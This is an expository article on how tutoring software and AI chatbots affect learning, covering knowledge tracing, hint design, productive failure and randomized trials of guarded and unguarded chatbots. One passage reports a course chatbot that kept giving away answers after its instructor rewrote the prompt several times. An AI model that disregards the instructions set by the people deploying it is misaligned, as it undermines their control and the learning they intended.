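Suppose the prior is 0.30, the guess rate 0.20, the slip rate 0.10 and the learning rate 0.15. Out of 100 pupils like this one, 30 know how to add fractions, and 27 of them get the first problem right. The other 70 don't know how, but 14 of them get it right by guessing. So 27 of the 41 pupils with a correct answer have the skill, which puts P at 0.66. The learning step adds 15% of the remaining 0.34 and brings P to 0.71. A second correct answer raises P to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. If the second answer is wrong instead, P falls from 0.71 to 0.35.

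Now suppose that the pupils have a chatbot open, so that even those without the skill get 90% of the problems right, making the guess rate 0.90. The same 27 skilled pupils answer the first problem correctly, but so do 63 of the 70 unskilled ones. P therefore stays at 27/90, or 0.30. The tutor can't learn anything about skill from assisted success when pupils without the skill succeed as often as pupils with it.

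The learning step still raises P to about 0.41, because the model gives an unskilled pupil a 15% chance of learning the skill from each problem, even a copied one. After 17 problems P would pass 0.95, a common threshold for mastery, without any evidence that the pupil had learned anything. A designer who raises the guess rate to allow for chatbots therefore needs to lower the learning rate as well.

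In practice, the tutor usually doesn't detect the chatbot, so it keeps the guess rate at 0.20, and three copied answers are enough to raise P to 0.99. Tutors commonly avoid crediting learners for answers the tutor helped with by counting only the first attempt at each step and treating a hint request as a wrong answer, but they can't do this for help from another browser tab.

The method's standard version also doesn't account for forgetting, so the bookkeeper who stopped reconciling accounts by hand would keep the same P through three years without practice. It records only whether an answer was right, so a pupil who writes 4/9 and one who types a wrong number at random get the same update, although a teacher would know what to say to the first.

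### Diagnosis from conversation

A language model can infer from the 4/9 that the pupil added the numerators and then the denominators. One answer could be a slip, so a careful tutor would check by asking for 1/2 + 1/3. If the diagnosis is right, the pupil should make the same mistake and answer 2/5. A diagnosis that predicts the specific wrong answer is much more useful than one that predicts only that the pupil will make a mistake.

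*A Benchmark for Math Misconceptions* (Otero, Druga and Lan, 2025) collects 55 misconceptions about school algebra, with 220 examples, and tests how well a language model matches the examples to the misconceptions. The model's scores reached 83.9% when the test was limited to one topic and took teachers' feedback into account, but the model had particular trouble with ratios and proportions. Current models would probably do better. However, each example came from research on a known misconception, whereas a real pupil's mistake may come from several misconceptions or from none.

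Diagnosis over a whole conversation is harder, because tutor and pupil work out most answers together. Alexander Scarlatos, Ryan Baker and Andrew Lan (2025), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs*, had a language model label the skills involved in each exchange and whether the student's reply was correct. They then trained another model to predict whether the next reply would be correct, and it outperformed existing knowledge-tracing methods. But students give these replies during tutoring, often straight after a hint, so the predictions are mostly about assisted performance. A tutor would need to set some unassisted problems to find out whether the predictions also hold when the student works alone.

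Developers can also test lessons on *simulated students*, which are language models acting as learners. *SLATE* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made language lessons, includes a simulated student that scored 70% on a pretest and did markedly worse on the posttest after a highly rated set of slides, though it got every question right on a separate test of near transfer. *SLATE* attributes the drop to expertise reversal, but this is a single case, and the usual explanation of that effect depends on the limits of human working memory. Simulated students are useful for catching lessons that look good but teach badly, though they are weaker evidence about why a lesson would fail with people.

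A tutor also has to use its diagnosis when it decides what to teach. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a learner travels down a map and collects points. The learner knows only some of the roads and takes the best route they allow. The teacher sees every road and the route the learner took, and may reveal one road. If the learner passed a turning worth 3 points and took one worth 1, the learner presumably didn't know about the better turning, so the teacher should reveal it. A lazier teacher could ignore the learner and reveal whichever road joins the most valuable places.

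Most of the twelve models in the experiment, the newest from 2025, chose roads much as an ideal teacher would after working out what the learner was missing. Human teachers varied more, and many used shortcuts. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that gives the same choices without representing the learner. The game was also simpler than tutoring, because the instructions stated that the learner always took the best route he or she knew, whereas real pupils make slips, guess and copy.

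In a second experiment, some of the models first had to list three roads the learner probably didn't know. Their lists were sensible, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse, although the same exercise had helped human teachers. A developer who tells a chatbot to diagnose the pupil before helping may therefore get a good diagnosis followed by help that doesn't use it.

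### How misdiagnosis shows itself

A tutor that overestimates a pupil sets problems she can't do and offers too little help with them, so she gets stuck, guesses or asks for the answer. Knowledge tracing also allows a direct check of the estimate. With the parameters above, a pupil whose P is 0.99 should solve about 89% of similar problems unaided. If she solves three out of ten, the estimate was wrong, and copied answers are one likely reason.

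Underestimation is harder to spot, because a pupil who gets help she doesn't need will mostly answer correctly, so the session looks like good tutoring. She may rush through the explanations or complain that they are too easy, but a pupil who is merely impatient may do the same. To tell the two apart, the tutor has to give her a problem without help.

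## Choosing between hints, worked examples and unaided attempts

Once a tutor has a rough estimate of what a pupil can do, it has to choose how to help her. Suppose she is solving 3(x + 2) = 21 and writes 3x + 2 = 21, because she multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2. The tutor could point to the brackets, show her a similar equation solved in full, or say nothing and let her find out that her answer doesn't satisfy the original equation.

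### The assistance dilemma

In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who built tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the name *assistance dilemma* to the problem of deciding when to give or withhold help so that students learn the most. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from their research centre, LearnLab, describes the benefits and drawbacks of each. Students who get little help have to work out ideas for themselves, but may get lost, become frustrated and waste time. A lot of help shows students ideas they would not have found alone, but they may pay less attention to those ideas and soon forget them.

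A year later Koedinger, Philip Pavlik and colleagues called the dilemma a fundamental unsolved problem. Theories of learning could often explain an experiment's result afterwards, but they could not predict how much help would work best in a new case. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, proposed to make such predictions with a formula:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

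P is the chance that a student succeeds at a practice problem. Sb and Fb are how much she learns from a success and from a failure, and Sc and Fc are what each requires of her, usually time. L is then how much she learns per minute. More help raises P but tends to lower Sb, because a student learns less from a success that the tutor mostly produced. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that a student learns 1 point from a failure and spends 5 minutes on it.

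| Help | Chance of success | Points learned from a success | Minutes per success | Points learned per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.61 |
| One hint | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 1.44 |
| The full answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

Here the middle option is best, giving the upside-down U that Pavlik and Koedinger expected. But the result depends on the numbers. If students learned much more from failures, because a good explanation followed each one, giving no help could be best. Pavlik and Koedinger report a working model for how far apart to space practice, and some progress on how to mix examples with problems. Other kinds of help would need their own measurements, and the right values change as a student learns, so the formula is more a research plan than a tool designers can use.

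McLaren's *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* describes an experiment in which a middle level of help worked best. It compared three levels of help for 87 college students in a simulated chemistry laboratory. One group got almost no help, one could ask for hints and got feedback on mistakes, and one followed a set series of steps. All three did about equally well on problems like the ones they had practised, but the group with hints did best on questions about the underlying concepts. The better-prepared students in that group gained the most, perhaps because they were better at deciding when to ask for hints.

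### Hint ladders

A *hint ladder* is a series of hints like Campione and Brown's graduated prompts, except that its purpose is to teach and the student decides when to see the next one. The pupil who wrote 3x + 2 = 21 might see:

1. Look at the brackets again. What does the 3 multiply?
2. A number in front of brackets multiplies every term inside them.
3. 3 times x is 3x. What is 3 times 2?
4. Write 3x + 6 = 21.

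The last of these, the *bottom-out hint*, states the answer. Here it gives only one step, so she still has to subtract 6 and divide by 3 to find that x = 5. Designers of language-model tutors have also adopted hint ladders. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes an eight-level ladder for programming students, from simple encouragement to a complete program.

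Hint ladders work best for a pupil who knows most of the method, because she may need only the first hint to do the rest herself. A pupil who has never seen brackets in an equation will probably need every hint, so she would be better off with a full worked example from the start.

All four hints above concern the next step. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) distinguishes next-step hints from strategic hints, which help with planning a solution. A strategic hint here might be "You want x on its own. What is in the way?" Without one, the pupil could fix her brackets and still not know why she was removing them.

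Designers will find it hard to predict which hint will work, but a system with many users can try several and keep the best. Schmucker (2025) did this with data from a million students, comparing 43,000 hints and other pieces of help that students saw after wrong answers. Choosing the best one for each question improved students' results in later practice sessions. Choosing a different one for each student, based on estimated ability and similar data, often added too little to be worthwhile. This is consistent with the research on expertise reversal, which compared forms of help that differed much more than one hint differs from another. It suggests that designers should write a good hint before trying to personalise it. However, Schmucker measured success during practice, and the hint that best helps students correct a wrong answer may not be the one that teaches them most.

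### Worked examples and self-explanation

Showing people the whole solution can be a poor way to teach them. VanLehn (2007) recounts a 1975 study by David Wood and David Middleton, in which adults taught young children to put together a puzzle. The children learned most from adults who gave them just enough information to make the next move. Three of the adults mostly demonstrated the entire assembly and then asked the child to copy it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

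Older students with written solutions do much better, because they can reread a line instead of holding the whole demonstration in memory. When John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) taught algebra, students who alternated between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one needed less practice time and made fewer mistakes on similar test problems than students who solved every equation. They did no better on problems with a different structure.

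Whether a student learns from an example depends largely on what she does while reading it. The pupil could study this one:

4(x + 1) = 20
4x + 4 = 20
4x = 16
x = 4

If she only checks that each line looks right, she is in the same position as the pupil who copied 11/12. *Self-explanation* means working out the reason for each step, such as where the second 4 in the second line came from. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) says that students who rely on full solutions learn only if they self-explain. That is a little too strong, since Sweller and Cooper's students learned without any prompt to explain, but a meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) found that prompts help, with an average benefit of about 0.55 SD.

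Simple prompts can be effective. Aleven and Koedinger (2002) changed a geometry tutor so that students had to name the rule behind each step as well as give the answer. These students got through fewer problems in the same time, but they did better on problems unlike the ones they had practised.

Worked examples also save time. In *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014) compared them with examples containing mistakes, problems with hints, and problems without help. Students who studied correct examples spent the least time and mental effort. No type of material suited beginners or advanced students better than the others, contrary to what expertise reversal would predict. So the reversal holds on average, but a designer can't count on it in every course.

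### Attempting the problem before the explanation

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, developed a method called *productive failure*, in which students first try a problem they don't yet know how to solve. They usually fail, and the teacher then explains the solution and compares it with what they tried.

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe a test of the method on 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had never learned about standard deviation. Students saw how many goals three football strikers had scored in each of 20 years and had to invent a formula for which one was the most consistent. Kapur had chosen the numbers carefully. Every striker averaged 14 goals, with a best year of 19 and a worst of 9, so neither the average nor the range could separate them. (The standard deviations are about 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4, so the second striker is the most consistent.)

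The students worked for 40 minutes, and each group produced about six different solutions, none of which was the standard formula or worked well. Their teacher then compared their attempts and taught the formula. Other classes with the same teacher learned the formula first and then tried the striker problem. On a test the next day, the students who had tried the problem first were better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at applying the idea to a new topic. Both sets of students calculated a standard deviation about equally well.

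Whole classes took one version or the other without random assignment, so this experiment is fairly weak evidence on its own. Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021). Trying problems first gave an average advantage of 0.36 SD (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and up to 0.58 SD in studies that closely followed Kapur's design principles. The higher figure warrants somewhat more caution because Kapur, who invented the method, helped decide what counted as following it.

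Productive failure seems to conflict with the research on worked examples, which found that beginners do better when they see a solution first, but much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Kapur and Roll say that productive failure improves understanding of concepts but gives no advantage in carrying out procedures, and many of the worked-example experiments tested procedures. A teacher could use productive failure to introduce the idea of an equation, but it would be a poor way to practise removing brackets. Kapur and Roll recommend using it for three to five big ideas in a semester, mostly in science and mathematics. The evidence is better for secondary school than for younger children.

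The failure is productive only because an explanation follows. A chatbot that keeps asking questions and never explains uses only the first half of the method. Help during the attempt seems to matter less. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), another meta-analysis, found no significant difference when students received support while they struggled (−0.08 SD, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04).

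### How the Cognitive Tutor worked

Long before language models, software was making these choices for many thousands of students. The best-known example is the *Cognitive Tutor*, which John Anderson, Koedinger and others developed at Carnegie Mellon from the 1980s onwards. Its authors wrote down the rules that a good student uses to solve each type of problem, along with rules that produce common mistakes. The program then repeated a simple loop:

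1. It shows a problem, and the student enters one step.
2. It compares the step with everything its rules could produce at that point.
3. If the step matches a correct rule, the program accepts it. If it matches a known mistake, such as 3x + 2 = 21, the program displays a message about that mistake. It marks any other step as wrong.
4. If the student asks for help, it finds a correct next step and shows the hint ladder for it.
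5. It updates its estimate of each skill, usually with knowledge tracing, and picks the next problem. When the estimates are high enough, the student moves on to a new topic.

Kurt VanLehn, who also builds and studies tutoring software, calls steps 1 to 4 the inner loop, which gives help during a problem. The outer loop chooses the next problem. Simpler teaching programs have only the outer loop, so they respond only after the student has finished a problem.

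Writing the rules took a great deal of expert work, and the program could not follow a sensible method that its developers had not anticipated. But it had no way to solve the whole problem at once, so students could not get it to do so by asking, although they found other ways around it.

### Help abuse and gaming the system

*Help abuse* means clicking through hints, without reading them, to reach the bottom-out hint. *Gaming the system* is broader and includes any attempt to get right answers by exploiting the software instead of thinking, such as entering 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts one.

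Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 students use a tutor at school and saw 24% of them gaming the tutor at least once. Gaming took up only about 3% of students' time, compared with about 11% for chatting about other things, but it was much more strongly linked to low scores on the final test (a correlation of −0.38). Frequent gamers scored lower than students who had started with similar knowledge. That makes it more likely that gaming itself did harm, but doesn't prove it, since students who are bored or have given up may both game more and learn less.

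Help abuse was much more common than these figures suggest. Aleven and colleagues (2006) wrote a model of when a student ought to ask for a hint, read one or try a step, and compared it with what students did in a geometry tutor. About 72% of the students' actions broke the model's rules. The rules were probably too strict, since students broke them so often, but the students were clearly not using hints as the designers had intended. Some had the opposite problem and kept guessing when they needed a hint.

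The model's advice was also sometimes wrong. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a study that applied the model to 38 students and more than 6,000 steps on which they had made a mistake. The researchers compared each student's behaviour across steps, rather than just comparing strong students with weak ones. Students learned more by asking for help when they partly knew a skill, but when they had very little skill, they made more progress after failed attempts than after hints. They may have known too little to understand the hints, like the weakest students in Seufert's study.

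### Keeping the answer within reach

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that reviews of the assistance dilemma advise designers to keep a bottom-out hint that students can reach, because a student who is truly stuck needs a way out. Removing that hint is the obvious response to help abuse, but it would also remove this way out. Confusion helps people learn only if they eventually resolve it. A pupil who still can't see what is wrong with 3x + 2 after three hints learns little from being refused the answer again, and may stop working or get it somewhere else.

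The answer can also teach her, because 3x + 6 = 21 is a short worked example of the step she couldn't do. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines (2008) estimated how long students spent thinking after they reached a bottom-out hint, and found that those who thought for longer tended to improve more. Clicking to the bottom is therefore not always abuse, since some students may prefer to learn from an example.

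Designers can change how much effort it takes to reach the answer. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* describes how students overuse help that takes too little effort and give up on help that takes too much. An AI tutor might wait a few seconds between hints, or ask the pupil to explain the answer before moving on. It could also set a similar problem straight afterwards without hints.

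### How much students learned from these systems

Claims about tutoring often start with the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above students in ordinary classes. With a gap that large, the average tutored student would outscore 98% of students in an ordinary class. Bloom used the term "two-sigma problem", after the symbol for the standard deviation, for the search for a cheaper method that works as well.

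Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, explain that the figure is misleading because it came from two dissertations by Bloom's students that both combined tutoring with *mastery learning*. In mastery learning, students must pass a test on each unit before they start the next. Mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 SD, and adding tutors raised them by another 0.8. Neither dissertation tested tutoring without mastery learning. VanLehn (2011) pointed out that the tutored students also had to score 90% on each unit's test, compared with 80% for those who had mastery learning in a class, so even the extra 0.8 was not all due to the tutors.

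VanLehn also reviewed experiments that compared different kinds of tutoring with no tutoring. *Step-based* tutors, such as the Cognitive Tutor, respond to each line of a solution. *Substep-based* tutors also discuss the reasoning behind a line, and *answer-based* tutors respond only to the final answer. The table combines figures from Kulik and Fletcher and from the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

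| Kind of tutoring | Gain over no tutoring |
|---|---|
| Human tutor | 0.79 SD |
| Substep-based software | 0.40 SD |
| Step-based software | 0.76 SD |
| Answer-based software | 0.31 SD |

VanLehn concluded that giving feedback on smaller pieces of work improves learning only until the tutor responds to each step, after which the benefit levels off. Most researchers had expected learning to keep improving as feedback became finer. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* illustrates the finding with physics homework. A pupil who learns only that x = 19/3 is wrong has to search her whole solution for the mistake. If the tutor marks the line 3x + 2 = 21, she has one line to fix and often needs no further discussion. The low figure for substep-based software is weak evidence that finer feedback does harm, because it comes from different studies with different students and tests.

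Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. They left out studies in which the software had failed or the school had used it badly. Gains averaged 0.73 SD on tests written by researchers or teachers, but only 0.13 SD on standardized tests. Locally written tests are better for checking whether the tutor taught its own topics, because they mostly cover what the software taught. A school deciding whether to buy the software learns more from standardized tests, which also cover much else.

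Effects in ordinary schools have been smaller. Kulik and Fletcher cite a government review of the Cognitive Tutor's algebra course in high schools, which found an average effect close to zero across six acceptable evaluations. Another review found a gain of 0.12 SD across seven studies in middle and high schools. The largest trial came later, when John Pane and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned the course to about half of 147 schools. The course had no clear effect in the first year, but in the second, high-school students gained about 0.20 SD, possibly because teachers had learned how to use it. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues (2016) found a similar gain, 0.18 SD, from ASSISTments, a free homework program, in a randomized trial with 2,850 seventh-graders at 43 schools in Maine. ASSISTments gives students hints and immediate feedback and also sends reports to their teachers, so the trial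 doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

A gain of 0.2 SD on a standardized test is about a tenth of what Bloom seemed to promise, but it is still useful when the software is cheap. It is also a more realistic benchmark for a new AI tutor used across a whole school system.

### Getting students to try again

None of this help is much use to a student who stops after a wrong answer. *Will They Try Again?* (Asher, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two small remedies on Siyavula, a South African platform for mathematics and science. The trial covered 164,532 students in grades 8 to 12, who completed 17 million practice problems. After a mistake, one group saw a short message encouraging them to try again, a second had the button for trying a similar exercise highlighted in bright orange, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

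Carnegie Mellon University's *Design Tweaks That Keep Students Learning* reports that the message made students 2% more likely to continue after a mistake, and the orange button made them 9% more likely. Together they raised the likelihood by 11%, the sum of the separate effects. With so many students, these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, Asher and colleagues measured persistence, not students' performance on a later test. Another exercise can help. *When the Finish Line Moves* cites research that links immediate retries with better learning, especially for weaker students, though it also raises the possibility that extra problems wear down students' persistence. But a student may press an orange button just because it stands out, and then guess again.

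The message had a smaller effect than the button while students could see it, but a larger share of its effect carried over to problems where neither appeared. The message may have changed how some students thought about mistakes, which a bright button is less likely to do.

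## Whether chatbots that hold back answers teach better

The Cognitive Tutor could not solve a whole equation for a student who asked, but a language model can. A student who pastes 3(x + 2) = 21 into an ordinary chatbot gets x = 5, with the steps shown, in a few seconds. Developers who want the chatbot to teach usually add *guardrails*, which are instructions or limits that stop it from giving finished answers.

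To find out whether guardrails help, a trial needs one group that uses a model with guardrails, another that uses the same model without them, and a test that both groups take without AI. A third group that studies without AI shows whether either version is better than no AI at all. Few trials include all three groups and such a test.

### The trial in Turkish high schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. In each 90-minute session, the pupils practised problems with their assigned help and then took an exam on the same material without it.

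One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but gave hints instead of answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook and notes. The table compares the average grades of the two GPT groups with those of the control group.

| Help during practice | Practice grade | Exam grade, without help |
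|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". It solved problems for them, so they did not learn to solve problems themselves. GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam than the control group, who used a textbook, even though their practice grades were more than twice as high. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions against reading this as a learning gain. The result gives a school little reason to replace textbooks with GPT Tutor, but a fairly good reason to prefer it to ChatGPT if pupils will use one or the other.

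The trial also can't show that withholding answers prevented the harm, because GPT Tutor had other advantages. Teachers had given it the solution to each problem and hints for common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and its answers were right only about half the time. Some of its pupils may have done badly in the exam because they had studied incorrect solutions, not because they had seen answers too early. To isolate the effect of withholding answers, a researcher would have to give both versions the same solutions and hints, and allow only one to state the answer.

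Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than earlier ones, so a chatbot that gives answers freely would now mislead pupils less often, but pupils would also be more tempted to copy from it.

### Hints against answers in other trials

An unrestricted chatbot did no measurable harm in a trial at the Technical University of Munich. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes how Patrick Bassner and colleagues gave 275 students a programming task. Some students used Iris, a tutor that gave hints but withheld full solutions. Others used ChatGPT, and a control group could use only ordinary web resources.

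Both AI groups wrote better programs than the control group and felt less frustrated. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how well students understood the concepts or read code afterwards, although the university's summary warns that the smooth progress students make with ChatGPT hides weaker learning. Only Iris increased students' intrinsic motivation, which might lead them to practise more later, though a single task can't show that.

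The Iris study could easily have missed a modest benefit. If its three groups were about equal in size, roughly 180 students used the two chatbots in total. By a rule of thumb that treats students' results as independent, a comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.41 SD or more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the difference between GPT Tutor and GPT Base in the Turkish exam at 0.18 SD. A benefit of that size from Iris would probably have gone unnoticed.

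In a smaller European trial, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi randomly assigned 122 teenagers to a "Socratic" chatbot, which guided them with questions, or to one that answered directly. The Socratic chatbot led to longer and richer conversations, but it did not significantly improve test scores, and more students found it unhelpful. The trial could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so it is weak evidence that the two chatbots teach equally well. It does show that longer, richer conversations are a poor sign of learning.

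Students in both groups struggled to apply what they had learned to new problems once the chatbot was gone. Students often struggle with new problems however they have studied, and there was no group without AI for comparison, so it is unclear whether the chatbots caused this.

EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets the classroom* (2025) gives more prominence to another result from the same project. Students who saw a chatbot's estimate of the value of the coins in a jar made better guesses if the chatbot also explained its reasoning. But this was assisted performance, since they had the estimate when they guessed. The explanation may have persuaded them to trust a good estimate without teaching them to make one.

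Contractor and Reyes looked for experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more actively, and found six. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The exceptions were the Munich trial and one in which written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Several of the six steered people without changing the chatbot, for example by requiring them to take notes. The six experiments are therefore reasonable evidence for keeping students working on the problem, but weaker evidence for a chatbot that refuses to answer.

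### Making students wait for the chatbot

A designer can also withhold the whole chatbot at first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group had an AI tutor throughout, a second had to read for ten minutes before the tutor appeared, and a third only read. All three groups then took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

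Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the wait would help, because students would by then understand the text well enough to ask good questions. Overall, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. The group with immediate access gained 0.34 SD over the readers, while the group that waited gained 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant. If the wait made no difference, chance would produce a gap between the two tutor groups at least that large about one time in fifteen (p = 0.066). The trial therefore does not support making students wait, but it is not firm evidence that waiting does harm.

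The chat records may explain why the wait did not help. Students with immediate access still read for nearly six minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared, perhaps because they had saved them up. They also became about 0.22 SD more confident about their scores, which had hardly improved.

This doesn't contradict the Turkish result, because the economics students had no exercises to complete. The tutor had no finished answers to give them and could only explain the text. The comparison group could not take notes, and rereading worked worst after a week in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The trial also doesn't count against letting students attempt a problem before they get help, because the students who waited spent those ten minutes only reading.

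### Guided tutors against teachers and ordinary courses

The most striking success came from a physics course at Harvard, where Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested a tutor called PS2 Pal. *What the Harvard AI Tutor Trial Really Showed*, a blog post by iatroX, which offers its own AI tutor, summarises the results. In this *crossover* trial, each of the 194 students learned one topic with the tutor and another in class. Half started with the tutor and half started in class. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

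The comparison was demanding because the classes used active learning, the kind of problem-based teaching that had beaten a polished lecture in the Harvard experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. But PS2 Pal did much more than withhold answers. Its designers had built in a sequence of questions and correct solutions, it revealed one step at a time, and students could go at their own pace, which is difficult in a class. Kestin and colleagues did not test a version that gave answers freely, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from holding them back. They tested students right after the lesson, on introductory physics at a very selective university.

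AI has also done fairly well in later comparisons with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors after an hour of teaching for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), British pupils got help from either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model that asked guiding questions while a human tutor checked its messages. Pupils helped by LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for those helped by a human. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so LearnLM may have been no better than the human tutors, but it was probably not much worse.

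Trials that compare AI tools with ordinary study are more useful to a school that can't afford human tutors. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to build AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using them at once or a term later. On exams taken without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes that started at once (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

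This trial is the best evidence so far that AI can improve unassisted performance over a whole term. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. But instructors also built practice exams, simulations and role-plays, often several for one course, and the trial was too small to separate the effects of these tools. Designing a tutor may also lead an instructor to rethink the course, which could itself improve students' performance. And not every tutor followed its instructions. One chatbot still gave away answers to discussion questions after its instructor had rewritten the prompt several times.

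A large trial with younger pupils is less conclusive. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils practised mathematics on the same software, with or without an AI tutor that withheld answers, and took a test a week later. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The Hechinger Report quotes Philip Oreopoulos, who led the study, as seeing "at least some hints" of a benefit over no AI.

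### Open chatbots and homework

Outside trials like these, most students choose their own chatbot, usually one without guardrails. In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, Jiani Li, Yidong Liu and Yong Ye (2026) randomly assigned 583 students in 12 analytics courses to different kinds of outside help. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher on practice problems than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam. Because the comparison group could also look things up, the lower exam scores probably came from something ChatGPT does that a search engine does not, such as solving the student's exact problem.

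Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied ordinary homework over a much longer period. They combined a survey of 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county with up to three years of school records. Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so they used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in pupils' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never did.

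After about six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20%. The Decoder also reports that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

The fall in exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which is enormous for a study of education. About half of that arises because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than single marks, so the same fall equals more standard deviations. On a single subject's exam, the fall would be about 0.7 SD, still more than three times the gain from the Cognitive Tutor in its largest trial.

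AI may not have caused the whole fall in scores, because other things may have changed when pupils started using it. A pupil who lost interest in school, for example, might start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop revising. But AI users and non-users had almost identical scores until the month the users started, and pupils not using AI extremely rarely had a fall as large as 20% over six months. These checks make it likely that AI did substantial harm, but they don't settle exactly how much. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, also points out that pupils reported their own AI use and that the study gives little insight into the quality of the exams.

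The evidence on high school and college entrance exams is weaker because pupils take each exam only once. The average loss by June 2025 was about 7%. Among pupils who had started using AI two or more years earlier, it was 24% for high school and 18% for college. The loss from five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by mid-2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a university course on mathematical proof, students with earlier access to AI got higher homework scores but showed no significant difference on the next exam.

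### What the chatbot replaces

Differences in what students would have done without the chatbot explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In Turkey, they would have worked through problems like those in the exam, and GPT Base let them skip that work. The Berlin economics students would have spent the time reading, and the tutor let them ask about whatever they didn't understand. At Harvard, the tutor replaced an hour of class with a sequence of problems, so the students still had to practise.

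Contractor and Reyes found that ChatGPT helped students learn even without guardrails. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The half who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. On average, they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The tests covered facts and concepts, which reading probably teaches at least as well as drafting paragraphs does. On a test of how to structure an argument, the same shift might have lowered their scores.

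### How students use it

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% had it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The table compares each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
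| Both | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Doing the work | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays on the first day. A week later, when everyone wrote a new essay without AI, their advantage was gone, and the fall in their scores was statistically significant. The 9% is only about seven people, so the exact figures mean little, and no group's result a week later was clearly different from zero.

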